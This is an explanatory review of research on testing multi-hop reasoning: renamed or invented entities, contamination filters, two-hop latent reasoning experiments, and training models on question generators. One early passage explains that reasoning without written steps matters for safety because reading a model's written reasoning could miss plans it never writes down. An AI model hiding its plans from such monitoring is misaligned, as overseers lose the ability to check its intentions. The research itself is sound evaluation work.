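An entity's relations can be enough to identify it even without its name. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), which describes removing names from training text, gives the example of the 44th president of the world's most powerful country, born in an island state, which still points to Barack Obama. Tighidet and colleagues addressed this by making some descriptions vaguer, such as "the greatest sprinter".

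Gu and colleagues used a filter instead. They gave GPT-5-mini each renamed article, told it that the article described something real under a false name, and asked what it was. They removed every article whose subject it identified. This is stricter than the test itself, where models aren't told that anything has been renamed. They also removed pages with clues in ordinary words. For instance, the renaming left "einsteinium" unchanged because it is written in lower case, so an article saying that the element was named after a renamed scientist would have revealed that the scientist was Einstein.

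The filter checks one article at a time, but a model that navigates between pages can combine clues from several. A stronger model might also recognise articles that GPT-5-mini did not. Mumbai, renamed Crescendo, belonged to a state called Lumeria from 28 June 1897 to 14 August 1986. Subtracting 39 years gives the dates of the British Raj, which ended on the eve of India's independence. Every date moves by the same number of years, so a model that worked out one real date could recover all the others.

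There is little sign that the models recognised the real entities behind the new names. In the renamed world, their closed-book scores were close to zero, so the questions alone did not reveal the entities, and their written reasoning in the navigation task mentioned no outside entities. A model could still recognise an entity without writing it down, which would raise its score in the renamed world and make the gap between the two worlds look smaller than it is.

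The filter may also shrink the gap by removing the entities that GPT-5-mini recognises most easily, which are probably among those it has learned most about. It removes their real versions from the test too, so questions about very famous people and places might show a larger gap than Gu and colleagues measured.

Newer models could recognise the renamed entities more easily because both worlds are public. A model trained on them might learn from the matching articles that Crescendo is Mumbai and then use what it knows about the city. Testers can avoid this by running the program again with different starting entities, new names and another date shift. Gu and colleagues estimate that a less exhaustive recognition check would reduce the cost to about $200.

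## 2024 to 2026: chains answered without documents or written reasoning

The main PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds tests give models documents, and the models can usually write out their reasoning. Other researchers want to know whether a model can link two facts stored in its weights and answer without writing down the intermediate step. They call this latent reasoning. It matters for safety because developers hope to catch harmful plans by reading a model's written reasoning, and that check would miss any plan the model made without writing it down.

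Invented entities don't work for this test on their own, because the model has learned no facts about them to link. Testers can first fine-tune the model on the invented facts, which means training a finished model further on a small set of texts. Or they can use facts the model has already learned and combine them in a way that probably never appeared in its training data.

### Teaching a model about invented couples

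In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models on facts about 693 invented couples. For example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and Hay is the bridge entity.

For 450 of the couples, the training data contained both one-hop questions and two versions of the two-hop question, one with a direct answer and one with written reasoning. These examples showed the models how to combine the facts. For the other 243 couples, the models saw only the one-hop questions. Each question and answer came in 30 wordings, so the number of training examples was

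450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580.

The test then asked the two-hop questions about the 243 couples.

Balesni and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four had learned the individual facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning, but they scored no better than chance when they had to answer directly. The researchers also measured the probability that the two open models assigned to the right answer. It was about the same as for an answer taken at random from another test question, so strict scoring had not missed any partial success.

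One possible cause was that the models stored the facts in the wrong layers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, from bottom to top, so if Hay's birthplace is stored in a lower layer than Russ's marriage, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, so this could not explain scores at chance. Balesni and colleagues still tested the idea by training the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into the layers above, and the model still failed. They also rewarded it for representing the bridge entity internally, but it learned to do this only for the couples in the training examples.

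#### Facts from the same document

Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts about a couple always appeared in the same training document. This is limited evidence that the model linked the two facts, because when Russ and Showing appear together, it can learn to associate them directly and skip Hay, as Balesni and colleagues suggest. When the researchers put facts about ten other couples between the two facts, accuracy fell to chance, although the right answers remained slightly more probable than random ones.

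The model also did better than chance without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts about the couple and ten others. It could then read both facts instead of recalling them.

#### One invented fact and one real one

In the last experiment, Balesni and colleagues made 17 small sets of facts linking invented people to real things. One fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. After learning these facts, Llama 3 8B had to answer questions such as when Nadia's favourite language was released, using information about Scala from its earlier training.

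The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and answered about 65% of the questions about the real ones. It scored about 20% on the two-hop questions. It would have scored about 65% if it had linked the two facts every time it knew both, so it apparently linked them in less than a third of those cases.

Balesni and colleagues regard this as definitive evidence that language models can link facts without writing out their reasoning. That seems right for favourite programming languages, which nobody can guess from a name. The evidence from some of the other sets may be weaker. In one example, Nadia was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model might guess the country without using the fact it was taught.

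### Why taught facts may not link

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible explanation based on a much smaller model, which had eight layers and was trained from scratch on facts about meaningless symbols. The training data contained every individual fact, but only some also appeared in two-hop training questions. The table labels those facts "practised" and gives the model's results on new two-hop questions.

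| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training |
| Not practised | Practised | Improved late in training |
| Practised | Not practised | Near chance |
| Not practised | Not practised | Near chance |

In all four cases, the lower layers correctly identified the bridge entity, so success depended on whether the upper layers could use it to look up the second fact. But when the model learned an individual fact, its lower layers did the whole lookup, and its upper layers only turned the result into an answer. The upper layers therefore learned to look up a fact only if it had been the second hop of a training question.

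Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training the upper layers on the missing facts, without adding two-hop questions. Scores on the failed combinations rose substantially. They also built a looped model, which passes its output through the same layers a second time. The layers that had learned a fact could then use it at either hop, and the model did well on all four combinations.

This fits the results for the larger models. When both facts were invented, the birthplaces in the test had never been the second hop of a training question. When one fact was real, it was always the second hop, such as Scala's release date, which the model may have seen in many contexts during pretraining. Balesni and colleagues conclude that a model can combine two separately learned facts as long as one of them is real, but they tested only an invented fact followed by a real one. Zhang and colleagues'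 results suggest that the reverse order would fail. A tester could check this by teaching a model the name of an invented boat owned by Scala's creator, then asking what boat the creator of Scala owns.

In tests with fresh entities, a model may not use a recently taught fact the way it uses one it met many times in pretraining. Thirty wordings are enough for the model to recall Hay's birthplace and use it in written reasoning. But Hay appears in only two facts, while a real country appears in thousands, often in combination with others. A model that fails to link two taught facts may still be able to link facts it learned in pretraining.

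### New combinations of known facts

Using known facts avoids this problem but brings back the risk of contamination. Suppose the question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended chain runs from Johansson to 1984 to the United States. But Johansson is American, and many texts mention her and the United States together, so a model could answer correctly without using her birth year.

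Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to remove such questions. Their method has four main steps:

1. They collect pairs of facts from Wikidata that share a bridge entity, which is always a country, city, university or year. They leave out pairs with another obvious connection between the first entity and the answer, as in the Johansson example.
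2. If the bridge is a country, they ask two language models to guess it from the first entity's name. The University of Washington is easy to place, so they drop it. The International Graduate School of English is in South Korea, which is harder to guess, so they keep it.
3. They search about 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections. If any document mentions both the first entity and the answer, under any of their listed names, they drop the question.
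4. During the test, they also ask the question with the first entity left out, for example "the year the person was born". If the model still gives the right answer, they assume it may have guessed and exclude the question. They also exclude answers in which the model writes down the bridge entity first.

Steps 1 and 2 produced about 100,000 questions, and the document search reduced them to about 32,000. Yang and colleagues then removed many of the questions about years, which far outnumbered the rest, and ended up with 7,232.

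They score a model only on questions for which it knows both facts:

score = two-hop questions answered correctly / two-hop questions whose facts the model knows.

A wrong answer therefore can't be due to a missing fact. The table shows percentage scores for the two best of the 41 models.

| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6 | 84.5 |
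| Year | 6,975 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4 | 7.6 |

Questions about years make up 96% of the set, so they mostly determine the overall scores. With equal numbers of country and year questions, GPT-4o would have averaged about 45%. The average therefore depends more on the mix of questions than on how well a model links facts in general.

With written reasoning, GPT-4o scored 92.8%, and most models did about as well with years as with countries. They could evidently combine the facts, but they usually had to write down the year first.

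Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because pretraining text combines facts about countries more often. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' finding about practised second facts, but neither group has shown that it explains large models' results.

#### How much the filtering matters

Yang and colleagues also made a comparison set with nearly the same mix of question types but without the filtering, and counted every correct answer. Average scores were about three times as high. They then examined Compositional Celebrities, an older set of two-hop questions about famous people. For 85% of its questions, the person and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public training collection. A model doesn't necessarily learn an association from one shared document, so the 85% measures how many questions could be open to shortcuts, not how many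 were answered that way.

Most developers don't publish their training data, so Yang and colleagues can't be sure from their search that a pair never appeared together in a particular model's data. They also used Google to check the country questions against a much larger collection, and removed any with a match. The scores of the five models that still had enough questions fell by only about 3% of their original value, so missed documents probably don't explain the high scores for countries.

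The clearest evidence comes from OLMo 7B, an open model whose complete training data are available. Yang and colleagues could therefore exclude questions whose first entity and answer appeared together in training. They found 110 remaining questions for which OLMo learned both individual facts at some point. It answered only 13 of these correctly at any point in training, but in 12 of the 13 it did so only after learning both facts, as one would expect if it was linking them.

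### Chains that run through numbers

Another set of questions, from January 2026, links unrelated subjects through numbers. An example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts are likely to mention Tesla's age at death and radon together.

The program starts with a question whose answer is a whole number n, such as an element's atomic number, someone's age at death or a state's number of seats in Congress. It then uses n to pick another element, the nth US state to join the union, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 + n. A longer chain can add a question about the state's motto or the day of the month on which the winner was born. A question about the state's number of counties gives another number, which can start a new link.

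Several precautions limit guessing and memorisation:

- Each template has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%.
- The program avoids descriptions that are practically names. "The 17th US president" almost always means Andrew Johnson, so it would hardly count as a hop.
- No chain uses the same kind of link twice.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the individual steps correctly and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. Missing facts or faulty questions are therefore unlikely to explain low scores without written reasoning, at least for that model. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance without written reasoning, which suggests that guessing contributed little.

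The table shows the percentage of questions that three models answered correctly without written reasoning.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

The prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no useful information, but the model can continue its internal computation while processing them. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Gemini's scores are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. The tester had to start the answer for it and mark any response with visible reasoning as wrong, which might have missed some hidden reasoning.

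The improvement over GPT-4 suggests that the low scores Yang and colleagues found on questions involving years did not reflect a fixed limit of language models. However, the two sets use different facts. Yang and colleagues also searched training collections for each pair, whereas the number questions were only designed to make shared passages rare.

In a related test, the prompt contained tables with all the facts needed for each hop. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question and over 75% of four-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. The model could follow the same kind of chain when it only had to look up the facts, so much of the difficulty seems to be in recalling them in sequence.

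### Newer models

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested models on a wider range of tasks without written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). They ran 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks and estimated how long people need for tasks that each model gets right half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Ward and colleagues call the estimate an imperfect measure of reasoning because some benchmarks test factual recall. They keep their datasets off the public web to prevent contamination.

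OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went well beyond this trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* puts its time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but Astra did so well on the existing benchmarks that the estimate depends on assumptions about harder ones. On a task called n-hop lookup, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%, even at ten hops. If the task supplies the facts, as its name suggests, this result shows that Astra can follow a long chain, but not that it can recall ten facts in sequence.

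A small informal test used newly written questions that do rely on recall. The longest chain in the table below starts with the city where Einstein was born. The model must find the longest river through that city, the last national capital on the river, the inventor the capital's airport is named after, and the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Shorter versions start further along the chain. The tester asked each question 20 or 50 times, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers.

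| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 |
| Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The Danube | 70 | 0 |
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |

Astra did better on every version, and its accuracy fell as the chain grew. But these scores come from repeated attempts at what is essentially one question, and the lower ones may include lucky guesses. Surnames rarely have fewer than four letters or more than ten, so a model that knew only that the answer depended on the length of a surname could choose among a handful of elements.

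Astra apparently has a looped design, like the small model that Zhang and colleagues used to overcome failures on two-hop questions. The loops might explain part of Astra's improvement, but OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general capability. Comparing Astra with an equally capable model without loops would help separate the two explanations.

### What each design can rule out

The designs have different weaknesses, so a success or a failure means something different in each.

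| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Two invented facts, taught separately | Recall of the full answer from pretraining | Whether a failure would also occur with facts learned in pretraining |
| An invented fact followed by a real one | Recall of the full answer from pretraining | Whether names give clues, and whether the reverse order works |
| Known facts, filtered by document search | Shared passages in the collections searched | Shared passages in private or newer training data |
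| Known facts linked by numbers | Most ordinary associations between the first entity and the answer | Rare shared passages, and training on similar questions |

If a model correctly answered a question that combines two separately taught facts, that would be strong evidence that it had linked them, because the tester controls everything the model has read about them. A failure is harder to interpret, since the way the model learned the facts may be the cause. With known facts, a failure is more informative, provided the tester has checked that the model knows each one, but a success is weaker evidence because the model may have seen the combination before.

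The last two designs also become less reliable with age. Yang and colleagues' questions are public, so later models may have trained on them. A program can produce new number questions, but only from a limited set of facts, because there are only 50 US states and 118 elements. A developer who trained a model on enough of these questions could cover many of the possible links, including some that never appear in ordinary text.

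A tester who can afford to pretrain a model could combine the strengths of both approaches by adding many documents about invented people to the pretraining data. Each fact would appear in varied contexts, but the first person and the final answer would never appear in the same document. The model would then learn the facts in much the same way as it learns real ones, and the tester would still know that the model had never seen them combined.

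## 2026: models trained on the question generators

Testers can invent the people in a test so that a model has read nothing about them, but they can't stop its developer from training it on thousands of similar questions. In two 2026 studies, the Cornell laboratory behind PhantomWiki used this kind of training to build better models. The results also help show what a test score means after a model has practised on questions from the test's generator.

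### A free supply of practice

Anyone who downloads PhantomWiki can run it as often as they like. A run of 55,000 questions would include the answers and use each of the 50 templates about 1,100 times. New entities don't prevent this repetition, because the question templates and the wording of the articles stay the same from one world to the next.

Developers now use many question generators. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) released more than 100, covering subjects such as algebra, logic and games, and recommends them for both training and evaluation. *RLVE* (2025) describes another 400. These are designed as teaching tools, so a task might be to sort a list by reasoning, even though an ordinary program would do it faster and more reliably. *TRON* (2026) adds 520 generators of visual problems. A tester therefore can't assume that a downloaded model has never been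 trained on generated questions.

The usual contamination checks are inconclusive for models trained on a question generator. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. But two PhantomWiki questions from the same template are near-duplicates by design, so such a check would flag either nearly all of the training questions or almost none, depending on how strict it was.

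Developers who train a model on questions from a test's generators can at least say so. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes a small model for quick decisions, trained on 60,200 questions from the same 15 families as its test, after a check that no test item was among them. It compares the model's score with those of models that had no such training, and calls the result "a real product fact and a weak scientific one".

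### Training with every article in the prompt

In the first Cornell study, published in March 2026, Kabra and colleagues trained four models with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They used four generators, and trained a separate copy of each model on 10,000 questions from each one:

- PhantomWiki, limited to friends and immediate family.
- GSM-∞, which produces arithmetic word problems.
- A Reasoning Gym program that asks how two members of a family are related.
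- A Reasoning Gym program that makes puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth.

The PhantomWiki questions came from 31 worlds of 25 people, with three more worlds held back for testing. Each prompt contained all 25 articles, so the models didn't have to search.

#### Learning from answers alone

The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to answer a question and receives a reward for a good answer. Nobody shows it how to reach that answer. In the method used here, called GRPO, the model usually made 16 attempts at each question, and the training program compared their rewards:

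advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If four attempts earn 1 and twelve earn 0, the average is 0.25. The successful attempts have an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. The program adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs questions that the model sometimes gets right, and a generator can supply them at any level of difficulty.

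#### Results outside the generator

Training on each generator improved the small models' scores on sets of real-world questions. Training on PhantomWiki raised the F1 of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, by 56% to 131%. These percentages are large partly because its initial scores were low, at 36 on HotpotQA and 14 on MuSiQue. The model also improved on the held-out fictional worlds.

As training went on, the models' written reasoning more often contained the correct bridge entities for MuSiQue and CofCA questions, even though the reward depended only on the final answer. This suggests that the models were following the chains more reliably as well as presenting their answers better.

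Training on real-world questions worked better than training on generated ones, and HotpotQA's own training questions helped most on HotpotQA. Two larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, improved less consistently. They were better to begin with, but Kabra and colleagues also had only enough memory for eight attempts per question with the first and four with the second, so the study doesn't show how much a large model could gain.

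#### How much was formatting?

A model can score badly because it puts its answer in the wrong place. To measure this, Kabra and colleagues trained copies of the models with a reward for putting the answer in the right place, whether or not the answer was correct. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's F1 on HotpotQA from 2 to 43, so formatting could account for much of its apparent progress.

Kabra and colleagues conclude that the other models must have improved by learning to combine facts. This seems reasonable for Qwen3-0.6B, since the format reward barely changed its scores. It is less certain for Qwen3-1.7B, whose HotpotQA score rose from 59 to 64 with the format reward, compared with 67 after real training on arithmetic problems. Formatting could explain most of the improvement from arithmetic training, though the differences are small enough that chance may have played a part.

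#### Copying solutions

The other common method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written solutions. Kabra and colleagues compared the two methods only on GSM-∞, which supplies the solution to each problem. The table shows accuracy on new GSM-∞ problems and F1 on HotpotQA.

| Model | Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
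| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM-∞ | 2.4 | 77.4 | 64.5 |
| | HotpotQA | 35.7 | 40.0 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM-∞ | 13.5 | 77.4 | 85.3 |
| | HotpotQA | 59.4 | 57.6 | 66.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the larger model's score on generated problems by 64 points without improving its score on HotpotQA. Of the smaller model's two versions, the one trained with supervised fine-tuning scored higher on generated problems but lower on real questions. A tester who took the GSM-∞ scores as a sign of general multi-step reasoning would have chosen the wrong version.

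Arithmetic practice helped with HotpotQA even though the two have no facts, documents or question templates in common. Kabra and colleagues see this as evidence of a general skill of combining information. Some of the improvement might also come from more basic habits, such as writing out each step and finishing with an answer.

### Training with a search tool

In *PhantomEnvironments*, published in September 2026, Kabra and colleagues made the task harder by giving models only the question and having them search for the articles themselves. Each search returned three articles. They trained four models on about 55,000 questions about a world of 1,000 people, with up to seven hops per question. They left out counting questions because a model could too easily earn rewards on them without following the chain.

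They then tested the models on six sets of questions, including FRAMES, which has 824 Wikipedia questions that take two to 15 hops, and both versions of SynthWorlds. The table shows F1 before and after training.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.1 → 60.9 | 44.2 → 64.1 | 16.8 → 55.8 | 36.1 → 47.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 30.3 → 56.4 | 29.1 → 66.7 | 11.5 → 37.5 | 21.8 → 42.3 |
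| MuSiQue | 21.9 → 39.4 | 24.5 → 44.7 | 9.4 → 35.9 | 17.9 → 27.2 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 17.7 → 34.6 | 23.6 → 39.1 | 8.6 → 30.8 | 17.3 → 26.7 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 9.9 → 34.2 | 15.6 → 40.6 | 3.8 → 27.0 | 10.3 → 18.3 |
| FRAMES | 12.6 → 27.4 | 16.2 → 35.4 | 6.8 → 23.4 | 14.1 → 21.6 |

Every model improved on every set, although the training articles were short, repetitive descriptions of invented people. Some gains may be large because the models used the search tool poorly at first. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, more than tripled its HotpotQA score, and part of that gain could come from learning how to issue a query and mark an answer. For this study, Kabra and colleagues don't report a comparison with models trained only on the format.

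The models scored well in unseen worlds of 1,000 and 10,000 people, so they weren't relying on memorised facts, but a model that had only learned the generator's patterns would also score well.

#### Why the knowledge advantage gap changed

Kabra and colleagues also trained copies of the models on 55,000 real questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For Qwen2.5-3B, training on real questions gave a higher average F1 on the three older sets, 56.7 compared with 52.2 after fictional training. Fictional training gave better results on SynthWorlds and FRAMES together.

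The SynthWorlds pairs help explain the difference. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 17.7 with real names and 9.9 with invented ones, a knowledge advantage gap of about 8 points. After training on fictional questions, it scored 34.6 and 34.2, and the gap was close to 0. After training on real questions, the gap was 11 points. In one of the two training runs, the model trained on real questions scored 37.6 with real names and 25.1 with invented ones.

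All the models were instructed to answer only from what they found by searching. In training on real questions, however, a model could still earn a reward by recalling the answer, or by recalling the bridge entity and skipping a search. In the fictional world, memory never led to a reward, so the model had to search. Qwen2.5-3B kept its factual knowledge after this training. It answered 14.4% of questions correctly on PopQA, a closed-book test of facts, compared with 14.2% before.

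The increase from 8 to 11 could be chance, since each score has a standard error of one to two points. The fall to 0 is less likely to be chance, especially because Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar change, from 8.0 to −1.5. The pattern was less clear in the other models. Llama's gap fell from 4.8 to 3.8 and Phi's rose from 7.0 to 8.4, and training on real questions still worked better for both on the newer sets.

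#### One query instead of a chain

In a further experiment, Kabra and colleagues added conditions to half of the training questions, as in "Who is the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice?" Models trained this way did worse on real-world questions than models trained only on questions without conditions, although the researchers had expected the extra complexity to help.

The conditions had created a shortcut. Suppose the question asks for the friend of Alice's parent who works as a biomedical scientist. PhantomWiki has more than 300 jobs, so only about three people in a world of 1,000 have any given job. A search with the whole question is likely to return those people's articles, which contain the words "biomedical scientist", and the model can then pick out the answer without finding Alice's parents. A condition that gives a specific date of birth makes the shortcut even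 more effective.

The models still did this when it no longer worked. One MuSiQue question asks what song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of *Valotte*. A model trained with conditions searched for the entire question, then tried five slight rewordings. The results mentioned both "Hey Jude", which McCartney wrote for Julian Lennon, and "Too Late for Goodbyes", Lennon's own song. The model had never established that Lennon was the performer, and it chose the wrong song. The model trained on plain chains searched for the performer first. After some brief confusion over the title, it searched for what McCartney had written for Julian Lennon and answered correctly.

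Larger worlds with fewer jobs and hobbies would make the shortcut less useful. A generator's designer could also run a single search for each question and remove the questions where that search returns the answer's article. Removing them matters for tests as well as training, because a model that had learned the shortcut could score well on them without following any chain.

### Does practice spoil the test?

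Researchers disagree about what a higher score means after this kind of training. On one view, practice spoils the test, because a model that has seen the same question pattern a thousand times no longer has to work out what the question means. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) explains that psychologists who study animals likewise have to consider an animal's earlier training and its familiarity with the equipment before they credit it with an ability.

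*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models on static benchmarks and found that those trained after November 2023 did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. The difference was 7 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The differences almost disappeared once every model had received the same additional training on similar questions.

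Much of the newer models' advantage seems to have come from familiarity with a format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored models on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, by the probability they assigned to each answer, the newer models had no clear lead. A lead appeared when the same answers were listed as multiple-choice options. The researchers object to comparing models that have had this kind of preparation with models that haven't, but they don't regard the preparation itself as cheating, since developers have good reasons to train models for the tasks that people want done.

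Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, apply a similar argument to reinforcement learning. Several mathematics models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored it by an average of 27 points. Wang and Heckel briefly trained all of them, first on one solved example and then on the test questions without their answers. In the second stage, they rewarded a model when its answer to a question matched the one it gave most often. The average lead nearly vanished, although models trained on the output of a stronger model kept some of theirs.

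On the other view, practice teaches the skill that the test is meant to measure, just as a student who solves algebra problems learns algebra without spoiling the exam. The Cornell studies support this view because their models improved on questions with different wording, documents and facts. Learning only PhantomWiki's grammar should not have made them better at finding out who performed *Valotte*.

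Wang and Heckel's results are a reason for caution about that argument, because gains on real-world questions may also come partly from familiarity with question answering in general. But the adjustment period in their experiment may have taught the original model some mathematics as well as the format, so the two models' equal performance afterwards doesn't show that they were equally good at mathematics before it.

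The evidence suggests both views are partly right. Training on a generator's questions improves results on enough other tasks to be worthwhile, but a score on the generator itself can exaggerate the improvement. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-0.6B's score by 62 points on GSM-∞ and 12 on HotpotQA. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but anyone who saw only the first figure would probably overestimate the model. Earlier training on the generator matters a great deal to people comparing how well two models learn or reason, but not to people choosing the more useful model as it stands, as long as the gains extend to their own tasks.

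### Measurements that could separate skill from familiarity

A new seed can't separate the two. Fresh versions of a problem reveal whether a model knows that particular problem, as *VeRA* (2026) shows for AIME, an American mathematics competition. Sixteen models did worse when the AIME problems had new inputs, and the drop was 13.2 points greater than on a less widely circulated set. A model that has practised on a generator wouldn't show this drop, because it has prepared for every version.

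A tester could instead change one part of the generator at a time, and run the model before and after practice on both versions. The share of the improvement that survives the change is

share retained = gain on the changed test / gain on the original test.

Suppose practice raises a model's score from 40 to 80 on the original questions and from 40 to 70 on the changed ones. The model has retained 30 / 40, or 75%, of the gain on the changed questions. The two versions should be about equally difficult for the model before practice, or the comparison will be misleading.

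#### Unseen relations

The Cornell models were trained only on friend and immediate-family relations, while the full PhantomWiki generator also includes nephews, great-grandparents and second cousins. Testing the trained models on those relations would take almost no new work. A stricter test would define an invented relation in the prompt, because the English words for the existing ones are already familiar. For example, a tester could define a person's "tavel" as the friend of their sibling, then ask for the job of Ruth Pellow's tavel. A model should be able to answer if it has learned to follow chains of relations, but may fail if it has only learned what to do with the words "sister" and "friend".

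#### New grammars

A tester could ask very different questions about the same facts by spreading a chain over several sentences, starting from its far end, or naming two people and asking how they are related, as CLUTRR does. Kabra and colleagues already have models trained on PhantomWiki and on the Reasoning Gym family questions, so they could test each model on the other's questions.

The test should also record how closely each pattern resembles those used in training. *AgentLTL* (2026), which tests how well models follow procedures, sorts 12 test templates by their similarity to the training templates. Four are longer versions of training templates, seven share some elements with them, and one shares none. If a model does well only on the four longer versions, it has probably learned the training patterns.

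Test designers can also reword the documents. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a test based on invented medical records, used a second language model to rewrite the records of 100 patients without changing the facts. This was to test whether Kimi 2.5, which had written the originals, had an advantage in reading its own style. After the rewrite, all four models tested scored lower on finding information, and there was no sign that Kimi had a special advantage. PhantomWiki's fixed sentences would be even easier to replace.

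#### Longer chains

A model trained on short chains should also handle longer ones if it has learned a general method, and the improvement on unseen difficulty levels in the March study is encouraging. But the longer questions used the same phrases, so they test whether a model can repeat a step more times, not whether it would recognise that step in another form. A tester should therefore combine longer questions with a new grammar.

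#### Real-world transfer

Improvement on real questions is the most useful evidence for people who want to use the model. It is convincing only if the model is also compared with a copy trained on the format alone and a copy trained on an unrelated generator, such as one for arithmetic problems. If training on arithmetic helps as much as training on family chains, the model may have learned something more basic than following chains between documents.

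*GDPevo* (2026), a test of whether agents learn from experience, notes that a lack of improvement is weak evidence of a failure to transfer if the training tasks contained nothing useful for the test. If the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure directly, the model may improve only by reusing a template. *GDPevo* therefore specifies beforehand which rules a model can carry over and what will be new.

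#### Equal practice for every model

Testers can also give every model the same training before comparing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between the benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, such a procedure leads to a stable ranking by the models' underlying quality even when developers train strategically.

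Wang and Heckel point out that suitable practice questions are often hard to find. On one mathematics test, a model's accuracy varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on which practice set it had used. A public generator solves this problem because it can make practice questions that match the test exactly. Testers can use these questions to prepare every model for the test, just as a developer can use them to prepare its own.

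The method requires access to a model's weights, so outside testers usually can't apply it to the leading commercial models. It also takes a lot of computation for large models. Reinforcement learning on 10,000 questions took about a day on four high-end processors even for models with at most 4 billion parameters. The method measures how well a model performs after this extra training, which may differ from the performance its users get.

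### Secret seeds and secret generators

The tester can keep the seed secret without extra work, then publish it afterwards so that others can recreate the questions and check the scores. But secrecy doesn't stop a developer from training a model on questions generated with other seeds.

Hiding the generator offers more protection, because a developer can't train on templates that nobody outside the testing team has seen. But the secrecy may not last beyond the first test, because testing a commercial model normally means sending the questions to the company that runs it. A test with PhantomWiki's usual ten questions per template would show the company all 50 templates. Even a random sample of 100 questions would cover about 45 of them.

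People can rebuild a generator from its output. ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of visual puzzle tasks, each with its own hidden rule and only a few examples. *ARC-GEN* (2025) describes a program that produces new examples for all 400 public training tasks in the style of the originals. PhantomWiki's nested questions about relatives would be much easier to imitate.

Secrecy also makes mistakes like PhantomWiki's faulty counting questions harder to find. Outsiders would have to take the tester's word that a low score reflects the model's errors and not errors in the question generator.

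A tester could publish the program that builds the world and computes the answers, along with one grammar for practice, and keep a second grammar and the seed secret until the test. Everyone could then check the logic, and the difference between scores on the two grammars would give some idea of how much a model depends on familiar wording. Once the second grammar has been sent to an outside company, the tester should publish it and write another. Testing models on the tester's own computers doesn't reveal the grammar to an outside company, so the tester can reuse the same hidden grammar for many of them.

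## Whether generated questions measure what they should

Secret seeds and grammars keep developers from practising on a test, but they don't ensure that the test measures what it should. A question can still have a wrong reference answer, or appear to need four hops when one is enough. Such faults distort the scores of every model, including those whose developers have never seen the generator.

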